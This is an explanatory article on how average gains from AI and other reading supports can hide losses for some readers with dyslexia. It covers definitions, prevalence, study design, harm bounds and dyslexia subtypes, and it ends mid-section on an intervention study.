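# How average gains in AI reading support can hide harm to some readers with dyslexia

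## Reading support, dyslexia and the average score

Reading support is any change to a text's layout, markings, explanations, speech or wording that is meant to make the text easier to read. Teachers and editors have long made such changes by hand, such as enlarging print or shortening sentences. Software now makes them on request, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can rewrite a page in seconds. Many of these tools are for people with dyslexia, who have lasting trouble reading and spelling words.

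Researchers usually test a reading tool by comparing people's mean score when they read with it to a mean score for reading without it. The mean change across all users is the tool's average effect. This average can be positive even if some users read worse with the tool, and nobody can tell from the average alone whether there are any such users or who they are.

Reading support is a form of assistive technology. WHO's *Assistive technology* (2024) describes assistive products as things that maintain or improve a person's functioning in areas such as mobility, vision, communication and cognition. They include wheelchairs, hearing aids, speech recognition and captioning software. Within this field, assistive language technology consists of programs that read aloud, take dictation, correct spelling or adapt a text for its reader.

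### Layout, cues and rewriting

The mildest kind of support changes the layout but not the words. *Readability Research* (Beier, Berlow and colleagues, 2021) listed the settings that common reading applications offered at the time. Amazon's Kindle app let people change the font, type size, line spacing and colours, among other things, and Microsoft's Immersive Reader also let them widen the gaps between letters.

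Added cues also keep the original words, but put something on or beside them. *Tailoring AI-Driven Reading Scaffolds to the Distinct Needs of Neurodiverse Learners* (2026) covers two such cues, highlighted keywords and pictograms (simplified pictures that stand for a word or idea). Other added cues include a voice that reads the text aloud and a chatbot that asks the reader questions along the way.

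AI reading support can rewrite a text by simplifying or summarising it. Simplification uses easier words and sentences while keeping the meaning; a summary also drops some of the content. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o model summarises news articles and revises the summaries towards a target score on Flesch Reading Ease, a readability formula. Such formulas compute a score from surface features of the text, in this case sentence length and syllables per word.

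Unlike a change of font, rewriting can change what a text means. A learning-support leader consulted for *Beyond Simplification* (2026) wanted people to be able to review AI-generated accommodations, since a small change of wording in an exam can alter the task. Many tools also combine the three kinds. A program that rewrites a passage will often break it into short blocks with more white space, so if people then read better, either change could be the reason. The study therefore includes a version with a new layout and the original wording.

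### What dyslexia is

The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) replaced a definition from 2002. It defines dyslexia as a specific learning disability in which a person has difficulty reading words, spelling them, or both. The person may make errors, work slowly, or both, and the difficulty persists even with teaching that works for their classmates. Severity runs along a continuum. Trouble with phonological processing (the storage, retrieval and awareness of speech sounds) is "common but not universal". Poor reading comprehension is included only as a possible secondary consequence of the difficulty with words.

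Carroll, Holden and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*, arrived at a similar definition through a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how the other panellists rated them, and then rate them again. The 58 panellists included academics, specialist teachers, educational psychologists and people with dyslexia. They settled on spelling and reading fluency, meaning accurate and automatic reading, as the key markers across languages and ages. An adult can therefore have dyslexia and still read most words correctly, but slowly. Some readers show only inaccuracy or only slowness, according to *Operationalization, validation, and universalization of the 2025 IDA definition of dyslexia* (2026).

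Neither definition sets a cut-off between dyslexia and ordinary weak reading. The International Dyslexia Association leaves that decision to practitioners, researchers and policymakers. *Reading the Room* (2026), the National Center on Improving Literacy's question-and-answer document on the new definition, treats cut-offs as still unsettled in the field. It adds that no cognitive test, family history or brain scan can identify dyslexia by itself.

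### Why estimates of its prevalence differ

Published estimates of how many people have dyslexia range from under 5% to 20%. *A systematic review of assistive technologies for children with dyslexia* (Paudel, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) repeats a figure common in writing about such tools, that 15–20% of the world's population has dyslexia. The best pooled estimate for children is much lower, at 7.1%, based on 58 studies combined in *Prevalence of Developmental Dyslexia in Primary School Children* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022).

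Much of the spread in prevalence estimates comes from the cut-off. Reading scores form a continuous distribution, with most people near the middle. *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades* points out that a line 1.5 standard deviations below the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary) takes in about the lowest 7% of readers, while a line one standard deviation below takes in about 16%. Defining dyslexia by such a line alone therefore largely fixes its prevalence before any child is tested. The pooled studies roughly fit this pattern. Yang and colleagues found a prevalence of 5.4% where researchers used the stricter line and 9.1% where they reported no cut-off. Studies with more than 10,000 children gave only 3.1%, and Yang and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the pooled estimate of 7.1% may be somewhat high.

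A second cause is disagreement about what a person's reading should fall short of. One can compare a child with other children, or compare the child's reading with the same child's other abilities. Wagner, Zirps and colleagues (2020), in *The Prevalence of Dyslexia*, trace a well-known estimate of 17.4% to a rule that accepted either: a child qualified by reading in the bottom quarter or by reading far below the level that an IQ test predicted. The two comparisons pick out different people. In a simulated population of 5,000, which Wagner and colleagues built from the norms of standard tests, they looked at readers at least 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Only 30% of them also had a similarly large gap between how well they understood speech and how well they understood print. (The 2025 definition has since dropped comparisons with other cognitive abilities, partly because schools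 had misused them.)

Diagnosis is also unreliable. Wagner and colleagues cite a study that applied several definitions to the same children. The definition based on a gap between aptitude and achievement agreed with each of two others only about a third of the time. After one year, 24% to 41% of the diagnoses still held, depending on the definition.

The "readers with dyslexia" in one study may differ quite a bit from those in the next. The same reading tool could therefore get a different average score in each study just because the studies recruited different people.

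### The skills that reading draws on

A reader profile is a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses in the skills used in reading. Five of these skills come up repeatedly in research on reading support. *E-Readers Are More Effective than Paper for Some with Dyslexia* (Schneps, Thomson and colleagues, 2013) measured four of them, or closely related ones, in 103 high school students, using typical procedures.

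Phoneme decoding is sounding out a written word from its letters. The test uses invented words such as "plim" so that readers can't rely on memory. The score is the number of these words a person reads aloud correctly in 45 seconds.

Sight-word reading means recognising a familiar word as a unit, without sounding it out. The test has the same form and time limit as the decoding test but uses real words. Fluent readers recognise most words on a page by sight and decode the unfamiliar ones, such as a new name or technical term. The two scores tend to be correlated, but a person can be much better at one skill than the other.

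Visual attention span is the number of letters a person can take in at a glance. Schneps and colleagues measured it by showing students a row of six consonants for a fifth of a second, too briefly for their eyes to move along the row, and asking them to name as many as they could in any order. Each student's score came from 24 trials. Researchers disagree about how much this skill contributes to dyslexia. Carroll and colleagues judge the evidence for a causal role to be stronger for phonological skills than for visual attention, but the span could still affect how someone copes with a crowded page.

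Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Paudel and colleagues give the example of remembering a phone number long enough to write it down. In reading, it lets a person remember the start of a long sentence until they reach the end. In the common test, a person repeats increasingly long lists of digits. Repeating them backwards is harder because the person must reorder the digits as well as remember them.

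Language comprehension is understanding words and sentences in any form. Testers measure it by reading a passage aloud and asking questions, so the person being tested doesn't have to read. It is related to reading comprehension but far from identical to it. Wagner and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.60 between the two across nine standardised American tests, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Good spoken language can partly make up for poor word reading, which Carroll and colleagues give as a reason why some children with dyslexia have serious comprehension problems and others don't.

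A diagnosis does not show a reader's particular strengths and weaknesses. All but one of the students in the e-reader experiment attended the same school for language-based disabilities, yet their sight-word scores ranged from 54 to 113, where 100 is average for a person's age.

### What studies measure

Reading speed, usually measured in words per minute, is the simplest outcome. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words per minute on average, according to a review that Beier and colleagues cite. When the support rewrites the text, speed is misleading and total time on the task is more useful, because a summary half as long takes half the time to read at the same number of words per minute.

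Researchers measure eye-fixation time with a camera that follows the reader's gaze. The eyes move across a line of print in jumps, and the reader takes in words during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. Researchers generally take fewer or shorter fixations as a sign that reading is easier. The sign is indirect because, as Beier and colleagues warn, a reader can look at a word without understanding it.

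Researchers normally measure comprehension as the share of questions about a text that a person answers correctly. The score depends a good deal on the questions. Some require finding a fact in one sentence, others require an inference across several, and a well-informed reader can answer some without reading the passage. There is no standard set of passages and questions, so a five-point gain in one study need not equal a five-point gain in another.

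Rated ease is the reader's own judgement, commonly marked on a scale from "very hard" to "very easy". A person may read a page quickly and correctly and still find it exhausting, which the other measures miss. But ratings also reflect what is familiar or attractive, and a text can feel easy because the difficult part has been removed.

A readability score is computed without testing any readers. It may help sort texts by rough difficulty, but a ten-point improvement after a rewrite does not show that the rewrite helped anyone.

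Reading speed, comprehension and effort can change separately. A reader who no longer struggles with each word may read faster, or may keep the same pace and think harder about the content, which a speed measure would miss. A support can also help with one skill but not others. Wider spacing may make letters easier to tell apart, but it doesn't explain an unfamiliar term. *Shorter Lines Facilitate Reading in Those Who Struggle* (Schneps, Thomson and colleagues, 2013) tracked the eye movements of high school students with dyslexia and found that reading on a small device raised speed by 27% and cut fixations by 11%, without reducing comprehension. Comprehension questions alone would have missed most of that benefit. A dyslexia specialist who advised on *Beyond Simplification* says that readers with dyslexia may grasp the idea and still need longer to get through dense text, so a study should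 measure time and effort as well as correct answers. A speed gain is also hard to interpret without a comprehension score, because a tool may speed people up by encouraging them to skim.

### Two groups, or one person twice

One of two basic ways to estimate an average effect is a between-group study, in which some people read with the support and others read without it. If people are assigned at random, the groups should be alike on average, and the difference between their means estimates the effect. But readers differ so much to begin with that a modest effect is hard to see without many participants. Beier and colleagues put the range of reading speeds among adults without any diagnosis at under 180 to as many as 750 words per minute.

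In a within-person study, everyone reads under both conditions, so stable differences between people don't affect the comparison. Because nobody can read the same passage fresh twice, researchers need two passages, and one may be harder. The second reading may also suffer from tiredness or gain from practice. Researchers address both problems by counterbalancing. In the e-reader experiment, Schneps and colleagues randomly split the students into four groups and varied which of two matched test forms each group read on paper, which on the device, and which came first. Over the whole sample, the effects of form and order cancel.

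Differences in passage difficulty and time of day do not cancel out for a single student. If a student read the easier passage on the device in the morning, the difference in their results reflects the passage and the hour as well as the device. What matters to that student is the individual effect, the difference between their own outcome with the support and without it. A between-group study cannot measure this effect because each person is tested under only one condition. A single pair of readings gives a noisy estimate, and a better one requires many readings under each condition, which few studies have time to collect.

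Most published results are therefore averages. Suppose an AI rewriting tool raised mean comprehension from 60% to 66% in a trial. A student with dyslexia, whose profile may resemble that of few people in the trial, is deciding whether to use the tool. What can that student learn from the average gain?

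## How a gain on average can include losses for some readers

That student cannot tell from a six-point average gain whether to expect a gain, no change or a loss. Each person has two potential outcomes, which are the results they would get with and without the support on the same passage and the same day. The individual effect is the result with the support minus the result without it. A student who would answer 12 of 20 questions correctly from the rewritten text and 14 from the original has an individual effect of −2, even if everyone else in the class does better with the rewrite.

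The average effect is the mean of all the individual effects. A subgroup effect is the mean for only those users who share a measured trait, such as a low phoneme-decoding score.

No trial can show both potential outcomes for one person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In Holland's example, a fourth grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, the child has a test score for only one of the programmes. Every participant in a between-group study likewise has a result for only one condition.

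Researchers can still estimate the average effect from such a study, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means. Holland calls this the statistical solution. It doesn't require knowing any one reader's results both with and without the support, so researchers can learn very little from it about how widely the individual effects vary around their mean.

Testing one person repeatedly under both conditions gives a closer estimate of the effect on that person. *Response heterogeneity*, an article on personalised medicine, cautions that such trials assume the effect of one condition wears off before the next begins.

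Researchers call a series of this kind in a single person an n-of-1 trial. According to *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, someone with no results of their own should go by the average from other people, while someone with a very long series can more or less ignore other people's results. In between, a weighted mix of the two may predict best. For the student who has only a published trial to go by, six points is a reasonable best guess if they resemble the people in the trial, but it could be a long way off.

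### A thousand readers

Suppose 1,000 people each answer one question about a text, and each person has one of two reader profiles, A or B. The numbers in this example are invented, so they show what is possible and are not evidence about any real tool.

| | Readers | Correct without support | Correct with support | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | 800 | 480 (60%) | 560 (70%) | +10 points |
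| Profile B | 200 | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) | −15 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 590 (59%) | +5 points |

The average effect is the mean of the two subgroup effects, weighted by group size: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. A developer who publishes only the bottom row reports a real improvement but omits that readers with profile B now give half as many correct answers.

The 15-point fall is itself an average. Some readers with profile B may not do worse, and some with profile A may not do better.

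### How many readers lose

Readers answering a single question fall into four groups. Some would be right with or without the support, and some would be wrong either way. Some would be right only with the support, so they benefit from it. The rest would be right only without it, and their share of all readers is the fraction harmed. Nobody can count these readers directly, but *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest limits on that fraction that the data allow.

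In profile B, 60 readers would answer correctly without the support and only 30 with it, so at least 30 must have gone from right to wrong. The number could be as high as 60, if all 60 lose their correct answer and 30 other readers gain one. In profile A, the support may harm nobody, and it can harm at most 240 readers, because only 240 answer wrongly with it. Across both profiles, the support therefore harms between 30 and 300 readers, or 3% to 30%.

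The same calculation works for any number of subgroups. Each mean below is weighted by subgroup size:

- Lower bound: the mean of the subgroup losses, with a subgroup that gains counted as zero. Here it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
- Upper bound: the mean of min(success rate without support, failure rate with support). Here it is 0.8 × min(0.60, 0.30) + 0.2 × min(0.30, 0.85) = 0.30.

A harmed reader would be right without the support and wrong with it, so the upper bound on the share of harmed readers is either the share who are right without the support or the share who are wrong with it, whichever is smaller.

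A researcher who never measured readers' profiles would have only the bottom row of the table. From that row, the researcher could conclude only that the support harmed between 0% and 41% of readers. The lower bound is 0% because there is no overall loss, and the upper bound is min(0.54, 0.41), or 41%.

An upper bound of 30% shows only that losses are possible, but a lower bound of 3% establishes that some readers lose, provided the success rates are accurate.

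### Why better measurement rarely settles it

Measuring more traits can narrow the interval. Suppose a further test splits profile A into two groups of 400. The share of correct answers rises from 20% to 60% in the first group and falls from 100% to 80% in the second. The average for profile A still rises from 60% to 70%, so the earlier table was correct, but it did not show the second group's loss. The bounds for all 1,000 readers become 11% and 22%.

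Exactly 80 people in that second group lose. Everyone in it would have been right without the support, so every wrong answer with the support is a loss. Kallus proved that the interval narrows to a single number only if, for practically everyone, the measured traits predict the outcome with certainty under at least one of the two conditions. Measured traits fall far short of this in reading tests, because whether someone answers correctly also depends on what they already know about the topic, how tired they are and whether they guess. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) add in *Path-specific harm decomposition* that a subgroup effect, however narrowly one defines the subgroup, is still a difference between two means and does not show what happened to any one person.

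Narrower bounds can still be useful. Kallus applied the method to a randomised experiment on counselling for unemployed people in France, where the outcome was having a job within six months. In one comparison, a hypothetical switch from privately run to publicly run counselling had a slightly positive average effect. Without information about the participants, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero, but it rose above zero once the calculation included traits such as age, education and work experience. The switch would therefore leave some people without a job they would otherwise have found, which the average alone could not have shown.

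For continuous measures such as reading speed and comprehension scores, researchers look at thresholds. If 20% of readers fall below 100 words per minute without the support and 28% do with it, at least 8% of readers must have slowed down enough to drop below that speed. Yan and colleagues use bounds of this type, taking the largest difference across all possible thresholds.

However, finding no harm at any threshold does not show that the support harms no one. The slowest tenth of readers with the support may be faster than the slowest tenth without it, and the same may be true for each of the other tenths, even if some individuals slow down. This is possible because the two slowest tenths may contain different people. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, gives this as the reason comparing the two distributions cannot rule out harm.

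### How much the worst-affected readers lose

A reader who slows by one word per minute adds as much to the fraction harmed as one who slows by fifty. *Treatment Effect Risk* therefore proposes a second measure, the average effect on the worst-affected share of readers. Calculating it would mean ranking all readers by individual effect and averaging the effects for, say, the lowest 20%.

The average effect on the worst-affected 20% of readers also depends on individual effects that nobody observes, so researchers can only bound it. This group must do at least as badly, on average, as any subgroup of the same size. Profile B makes up 20% of readers, so in the original example the worst-affected 200 readers lose at least 15 points on average. They lose exactly 15 points if only 30 people lose their correct answer and the other 170 are unaffected. If 300 people lose it, the average loss is 100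 points, because the worst-affected 200 all go from right to wrong.

For a single yes/no question, this measure adds no information beyond the average effect and the fraction harmed. It is more informative for speed or test scores, where it distinguishes many slight losses from a few severe ones. With these outcomes, the average effect can also differ in direction from the effect on most readers. If 900 readers slow by 1 word per minute and 100 speed up by 59, the average effect is a gain of 5 words per minute, even though 90% of readers are slower.

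In the French data, the switch to public counselling raised employment by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). Yet Kallus found, at 90% confidence, that the average effect was negative in a subgroup of about 56% of participants, identified by their traits. An analysis that used only four of the traits detected no significant risk. The 56% is the size of the subgroup, not the share of people harmed. When the outcome is yes/no and the average effect is positive, fewer people lose than gain, so those who lose cannot be a majority. Many members of the subgroup were probably unaffected.

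### Three situations with similar averages

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023), in *Causal quartets*, graphed different sets of individual effects that all have the same mean. In one graph everyone gains equally, in another everyone gains but by different amounts, in a third some people gain and others lose, and in the last a few people gain a lot and the rest gain nothing. They also discuss a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, it may have saved 250 and killed none, or saved 350 and killed 100.

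For reading support, three situations are worth keeping apart. Each row below describes 1,000 readers with the same two profiles.

| Situation | Profile A | Profile B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses cancel | 600 readers, +10 points | 400 readers, −15 points | 0 |
| Positive average with a losing minority | 800 readers, +10 points | 200 readers, −15 points | +5 points |
| Unequal gains with no losing group | 800 readers, +6 points | 200 readers, +1 point | +5 points |

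Between the first two rows, the support's effect on each profile stays the same and only the mix of readers changes. As Gelman and colleagues put it, the average effect "depends on who is being averaged over". A study that recruited only readers with profile A would report a 10-point gain, and one with 400 readers from profile B would report no effect. The varied samples in dyslexia research could produce conflicting results like these.

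An average effect of zero is the easiest of these results to misjudge. A developer might drop a feature that helps 600 people, or keep it because they think it is harmless. Gains and losses can also cancel within one person. Yan and colleagues give an example of a treatment that changes no one's final outcome because, for each person, one of its two causal pathways does harm and the other offsets it. A summary might work like this for a reader who benefits from fewer words but struggles without an explanation that was cut.

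Researchers call it a crossover interaction when a support helps people at one end of a trait and hinders people at the other. This can produce both cancelling effects and a losing minority. Unequal gains also involve an interaction, because the size of the effect depends on the profile, but not a crossover. In the last row of the table, the gap between the profiles widens by five points, which may be unfair, but neither group is worse off than before. A finding that some readers benefited less than others therefore doesn't show that the support made them worse off.

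Some readers can do worse even when every subgroup improves on average. If profile B goes from 30% to 31% correct, up to 30% of those readers could have answered correctly without the support but incorrectly with it, while a slightly larger share did the reverse.

### How Simpson's paradox differs

Simpson's paradox, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), refers to an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into groups. People sometimes use the term more loosely for any conflict between an average and its subgroups. In Simpson's original example, half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated ones, but recovery was more common with the treatment among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). This happened because women recovered less often than men whether or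 not they had the treatment, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones.

A reading app could easily produce the same pattern from its usage records. Suppose a support raises everyone's score by 10 points, from 60% to 70% for readers with profile A and from 30% to 40% for readers with profile B. People with profile B find reading harder, so more of them turn it on. Of the 500 users with the support on, 400 have profile B, compared with 100 of the 500 users with it off. Users with the support on then average 46%, while those with it off average 54%. The support appears to lower scores by eight points, even though it raised them by 10 points for both profiles.

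The mistake there is to treat the difference between the two groups as the average effect of the support. In the three situations in the table, the average effect is correct because the mix of readers is the same with and without the support. Random assignment prevents this kind of reversal when it gives both groups the same mix of profiles, but a minority of readers would still do worse with the support, even in a perfectly run trial.

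### The case for averages

Researchers have good reasons to study averages. Gelman and colleagues, who want more attention paid to variation, acknowledge that the difference between two randomised groups is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, and that differences between subgroups are much harder to estimate. The fraction of readers harmed is even harder to estimate. Testing a million more readers would not narrow the 3% to 30% interval unless researchers also measured more about them.

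The average is also what a planner often needs. A school that must print one version of an exam for all 1,000 readers cannot act on individual effects. If a correct answer is worth the same whoever gives it, the school should choose the version that produces 590 correct answers over the one that produces 540. Kallus notes that the average effect measures the change in social welfare when each person's outcome represents their welfare.

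Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain that a policy that must keep the number of harmed patients below some limit generally does worse overall than one that aims only for the best expected outcome, because it has fewer options. When the outcome is death, this means more deaths. Nobody could check whether the policy had spared anyone, because nobody can observe which patients a treatment harmed. They propose instead that a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant features do worse with it on average, which a trial can test.

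When there are more than two options, counting harmed individuals can also rank them in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example with three ways of managing tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better result than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better result than strong ones. But no treatment gives at least two-thirds of patients a better result than weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to the option that harms fewer people than it helps would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with no treatment. This happens because the count ignores the size of each gain and loss. Expected utility, which scores every outcome and averages the scores, cannot produce a circular ranking, and with the simple scores in the example it ranks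 all three options equal. A school that compared three page formats by counting who did worse could have the same problem.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl objected to leaving individual harm out of decisions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder*, replied that the two approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. This is easy to confirm for a yes/no outcome when gains and losses count equally, because the average effect is the share of readers who gain minus the share who lose. The approaches can lead to different decisions when a loss caused by the support matters more than an equal gain, which is one reading of "first, do no harm". Suppose a lost answer counts twice as much as a gained one. The support in the 1,000-reader example is then worth introducing only if it harms fewer than 5% of readers, but the share harmed could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, so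 we can't tell whether it meets that condition.

Even someone who rejects that extra weight has a reason to look at profiles. Sarvet and Stensrud define harm using the relevant features known about a person, so once a school knows which readers have profile B, giving them the support counts as harming them. It also lowers the total number of correct answers. If only the readers with profile A used the support, 560 of them and 60 readers with profile B would answer correctly. That total of 620 is 30 more than if everyone used it.

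## How people with dyslexia differ from one another

A school can withhold a support from readers with profile B only if it can identify them, and real readers are harder to tell apart than the two invented profiles. Researchers agree that people with dyslexia differ a good deal, but they disagree about how many kinds of reader there are and whether distinct kinds exist at all. Most of their studies measure what people can do rather than how they respond to a reading tool. Such studies can show that a tool might help some people and hinder others, but they can't show that any tool actually does so.

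### One reading profile, several causes

Researchers often sort readers with dyslexia by the words they get wrong. Under the dual-route account, phoneme decoding and sight-word reading are separate routes from print to speech. Readers need phoneme decoding for invented words and sight-word reading for irregular words such as "yacht". Someone who struggles only with invented words has phonological dyslexia, and someone who struggles only with irregular words has surface dyslexia. *Dissociations between developmental dyslexias and attention deficits*, a 2015 article in this tradition, lists several more types, each with its own pattern of errors and damaged component of the reading process.

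Most children with dyslexia struggle with both kinds of word. *New Insights on Developmental Dyslexia Subtypes* (Zoubrinetzky, Bielle and Valdois, 2014) cites estimates that 53% to 76% have this mixed profile. The dual-route account does not easily explain this, because it attributes a mixed profile to two separate faults, and there is no obvious reason for two faults to be more common than one.

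Zoubrinetzky and colleagues recruited 71 French-speaking children with the mixed profile, who were about ten and a half on average and read roughly three years behind their age. The researchers tested two skills that might explain this profile. For phoneme awareness, the ability to pick out and manipulate speech sounds, children did three spoken tasks, such as saying "placard" without its first sound. For visual attention span, they named letters from a briefly shown row, as in the e-reader experiment. A child had a deficit if they scored below the 10th percentile of 71 children of the same age without reading problems.

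Of the 71 children, 23 had only a phonological deficit, 24 had only a visual attention span deficit, 12 had both and 12 had neither. If a mixed profile required both deficits, most of the children should have had both, but only 12 did.

Zoubrinetzky and colleagues next compared 14 children from each of the two single-deficit groups, matched for age and reading level. The two sets of children read real words equally badly. They also read invented words equally badly, although many researchers treat trouble with invented words as the hallmark of a phonological deficit. They differed most clearly in spelling. Children with a visual attention span deficit spelled invented words as well as other children of their age, but those with a phonological deficit did not.

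A low score on the usual test of phoneme decoding shows that a person has trouble sounding words out, but not why. Two people with the same low score might need quite different help.

### How common each deficit is

Another French study had very different results. Saksida, Iannuzzi and colleagues (2016), in *Phonological skills, visual attention span, and visual stress in developmental dyslexia*, tested 164 children with dyslexia and found that 92.1% made unusually many errors on phonological tasks. Only 28.1% had a visual attention span deficit, and all of those children also had a phonological deficit. Saksida and colleagues suggest that their strict entry criteria, which required severe reading problems and excluded other disorders, may have exaggerated the role of phonology. But Zoubrinetzky and colleagues also chose severely impaired readers and excluded children with attention or language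 disorders, so the criteria probably don't explain the whole difference.

Other researchers have compared phonological skill with naming speed, or how fast a person can name a series of familiar items, such as digits or pictured objects. In *The cognitive basis of dyslexia in school‐aged children*, Dębska, Łuniewska and colleagues (2021) tested 51 Polish children with severe reading problems on both skills and several others. *Flicker fusion thresholds as a clinical identifier of a magnocellular-deficit dyslexic subgroup* gives figures for another 54 people with dyslexia.

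| Study | Second skill tested | Phonological deficit only | Second deficit only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoubrinetzky and colleagues | Visual attention span | 32% | 34% | 17% | 17% |
| Saksida and colleagues | Visual attention span | about 70% | 0% | 28% | about 2% |
| Dębska and colleagues | Naming speed | 37% | 12% | 14% | 37% |
| *Flicker fusion thresholds* | Naming speed | 19% | 22% | 33% | 26% |

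The rows are not strictly comparable. For instance, Saksida and colleagues counted slow naming as a phonological deficit, while Dębska and colleagues counted it separately.

The cut-offs also differ. Dębska and colleagues required a score at least 1.65 standard deviations below the typical readers' mean (about the bottom 5% of scores), while *Flicker fusion thresholds* used a cut-off of one standard deviation below the level expected for a person's age. Dębska and colleagues also criticise several earlier studies for using small comparison groups and removing the lowest scorers from them. Removing those scorers makes the typical range look narrower and higher than it is, so more children with dyslexia seem to have a deficit.

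A person can have a deficit and still be a typical reader. When Dębska and colleagues relaxed their cut-off to one standard deviation, 28 children were weak in phonology but not in naming speed, and 11 of them were typical readers. Another 20 were weak only in naming speed, and half of them were typical readers. Of the 19 children weak in both, 18 had dyslexia. Two mild weaknesses together were therefore a much better sign of dyslexia than either one alone.

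Visual attention span hardly mattered in the Polish sample. *What Is Going on with Visual Attention in Reading and Dyslexia?* (Perry and Long, 2022) reviewed 18 recent articles and concluded that it is typically a small but significant predictor of reading ability, even after allowing for phonological skill. This is a larger role than Saksida and colleagues found, but a smaller one than the 2014 results suggest.

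### One cause, two routes or many risks

Single-deficit accounts trace dyslexia to one core problem, usually a phonological one. They can explain the mixed profile through self-teaching. A child who sounds out an unfamiliar word correctly gets a chance to memorise its spelling and later recognise it on sight. A child who can't sound words out misses these chances, so one early weakness ends up impairing both sounding out and sight recognition.

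Ziegler, Perry and Zorzi (2014), in *Modelling reading development through phonological decoding and self-teaching*, built a computer simulation of how children learn to read by sounding out words. They gave it a store of spoken words and a few letter-to-sound rules. It decoded printed words, matched the results to spoken words in its store, and used each match to improve its decoding. In its most lenient setting, it learned over 80% of some 32,700 words. It learned far fewer when the researchers corrupted the speech sounds, and it also learned fewer when they swapped neighbouring letters, so that "cat" might be read as "act". Either a phonological or a visual problem could therefore cause dyslexia in principle, though the simulation can't show how often each one does so in children.

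The single-deficit account is less accurate as a description of everyone with dyslexia. In *Bridging sensory and language theories of dyslexia*, O'Brien and Yeatman (2020) used phonological scores alone to predict who had a diagnosis. They correctly identified 66.7% of the people with dyslexia and 68.2% of those without it.

According to multiple-deficit accounts, no single weakness is necessary or sufficient for dyslexia. Each weakness raises the probability of dyslexia, and strengths elsewhere can offset it. This fits the Polish children who had weak phonology but read normally. These accounts are also harder to refute, because they are compatible with almost any combination of strengths and weaknesses. Lorusso and Toraldo (2023), in *Revisiting Multifactor Models of Dyslexia*, cite an earlier comparison of the accounts in which a hybrid did best. In the hybrid, some people have one deficit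 that explains their difficulty and others have several.

Lorusso and Toraldo also proposed a more testable version, in which the harm done by one weakness depends on a person's other skills. Poor short-term memory would matter little to someone whose other reading skills were strong, but a lot to someone already close to the limit of what they could manage. Data from 55 children with dyslexia fitted this model, but the result is preliminary because the sample was small and came from an existing clinical database. If it holds, measuring only one skill may not be enough to predict which readers will struggle when a tool demands more of that skill.

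### Types or positions on a scale

Several weaknesses could contribute to dyslexia without producing separate types of reader. People could be spread continuously across every combination of strengths and weaknesses, with no natural gaps dividing them into groups.

In *Are there distinct subtypes of developmental dyslexia?*, Chalmpe and Vlachos (2025) gave 101 Greek children with dyslexia 18 tests covering phonology, memory, attention, processing speed, vision and movement. They then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar scores, and found clusters of 39, 59 and 3 children. They interpret these clusters as three distinct subtypes of dyslexia.

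The evidence for subtypes is weak. The first cluster had 39 children, the second had 59, and the third had three. Children in the first cluster scored lower than those in the second in all seven areas tested, significantly so in five, but they were also younger. The two clusters seem to differ more in severity or age than in kind. The largest difference by far was in balancing while standing still, where the second cluster scored twice as high as the first. Balance scores also had a much wider spread than scores on the other tests, and a test like that can dominate a cluster analysis unless researchers first put all the tests on a common scale.

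Attempts to sort adults into groups have also given unclear results. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Functional Reading Difficulties in Polish Adults* (2026) analysed 80 weak readers, and two statistical criteria favoured three groups while another favoured four. *Phonological decoding and orthographic learning in poor and typical adult readers* grouped readers by decoding speed, and 16 of the 17 typical readers fell in the same cluster as five poor readers, two of whom had diagnosed dyslexia.

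Dębska and colleagues treat dyslexia as the low end of a continuum and say that evidence for clearly separable subtypes is missing. That seems the better interpretation of these results. Reader profiles can still be useful, since a crossover interaction can occur along a continuous scale. But researchers should keep each person's actual scores, because dividing people into types puts some very similar readers in different groups.

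### Who improves with teaching

Most of the studies so far tested people once. *Uncovering subgroup heterogeneity in dyslexia intervention outcomes using explainable machine learning* (Tan and Ali, 2026) used scores from before and after teaching for 132 students in Singapore, all diagnosed with dyslexia. The students were about eight years old at the start and had lessons in letter-sound patterns for about three hours a week, in classes of one to four. The teaching lasted 33.62 months on average, but ranged from 5 to 115 months.

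Tan and Ali found their subgroups in three steps:

- An earlier study had divided the students by their gains in reading and spelling. The 65 with larger gains were "responders" and the 67 with smaller gains or none were "non-responders".
- A machine-learning model predicted which of these two labels a student would get, using 196 variables from before the teaching. Most of the variables were differences between pairs of test scores.
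- For each student, a method called LIME estimated how strongly each variable had pushed the model towards its prediction. Tan and Ali then clustered the students by these estimates, separately for responders and non-responders.

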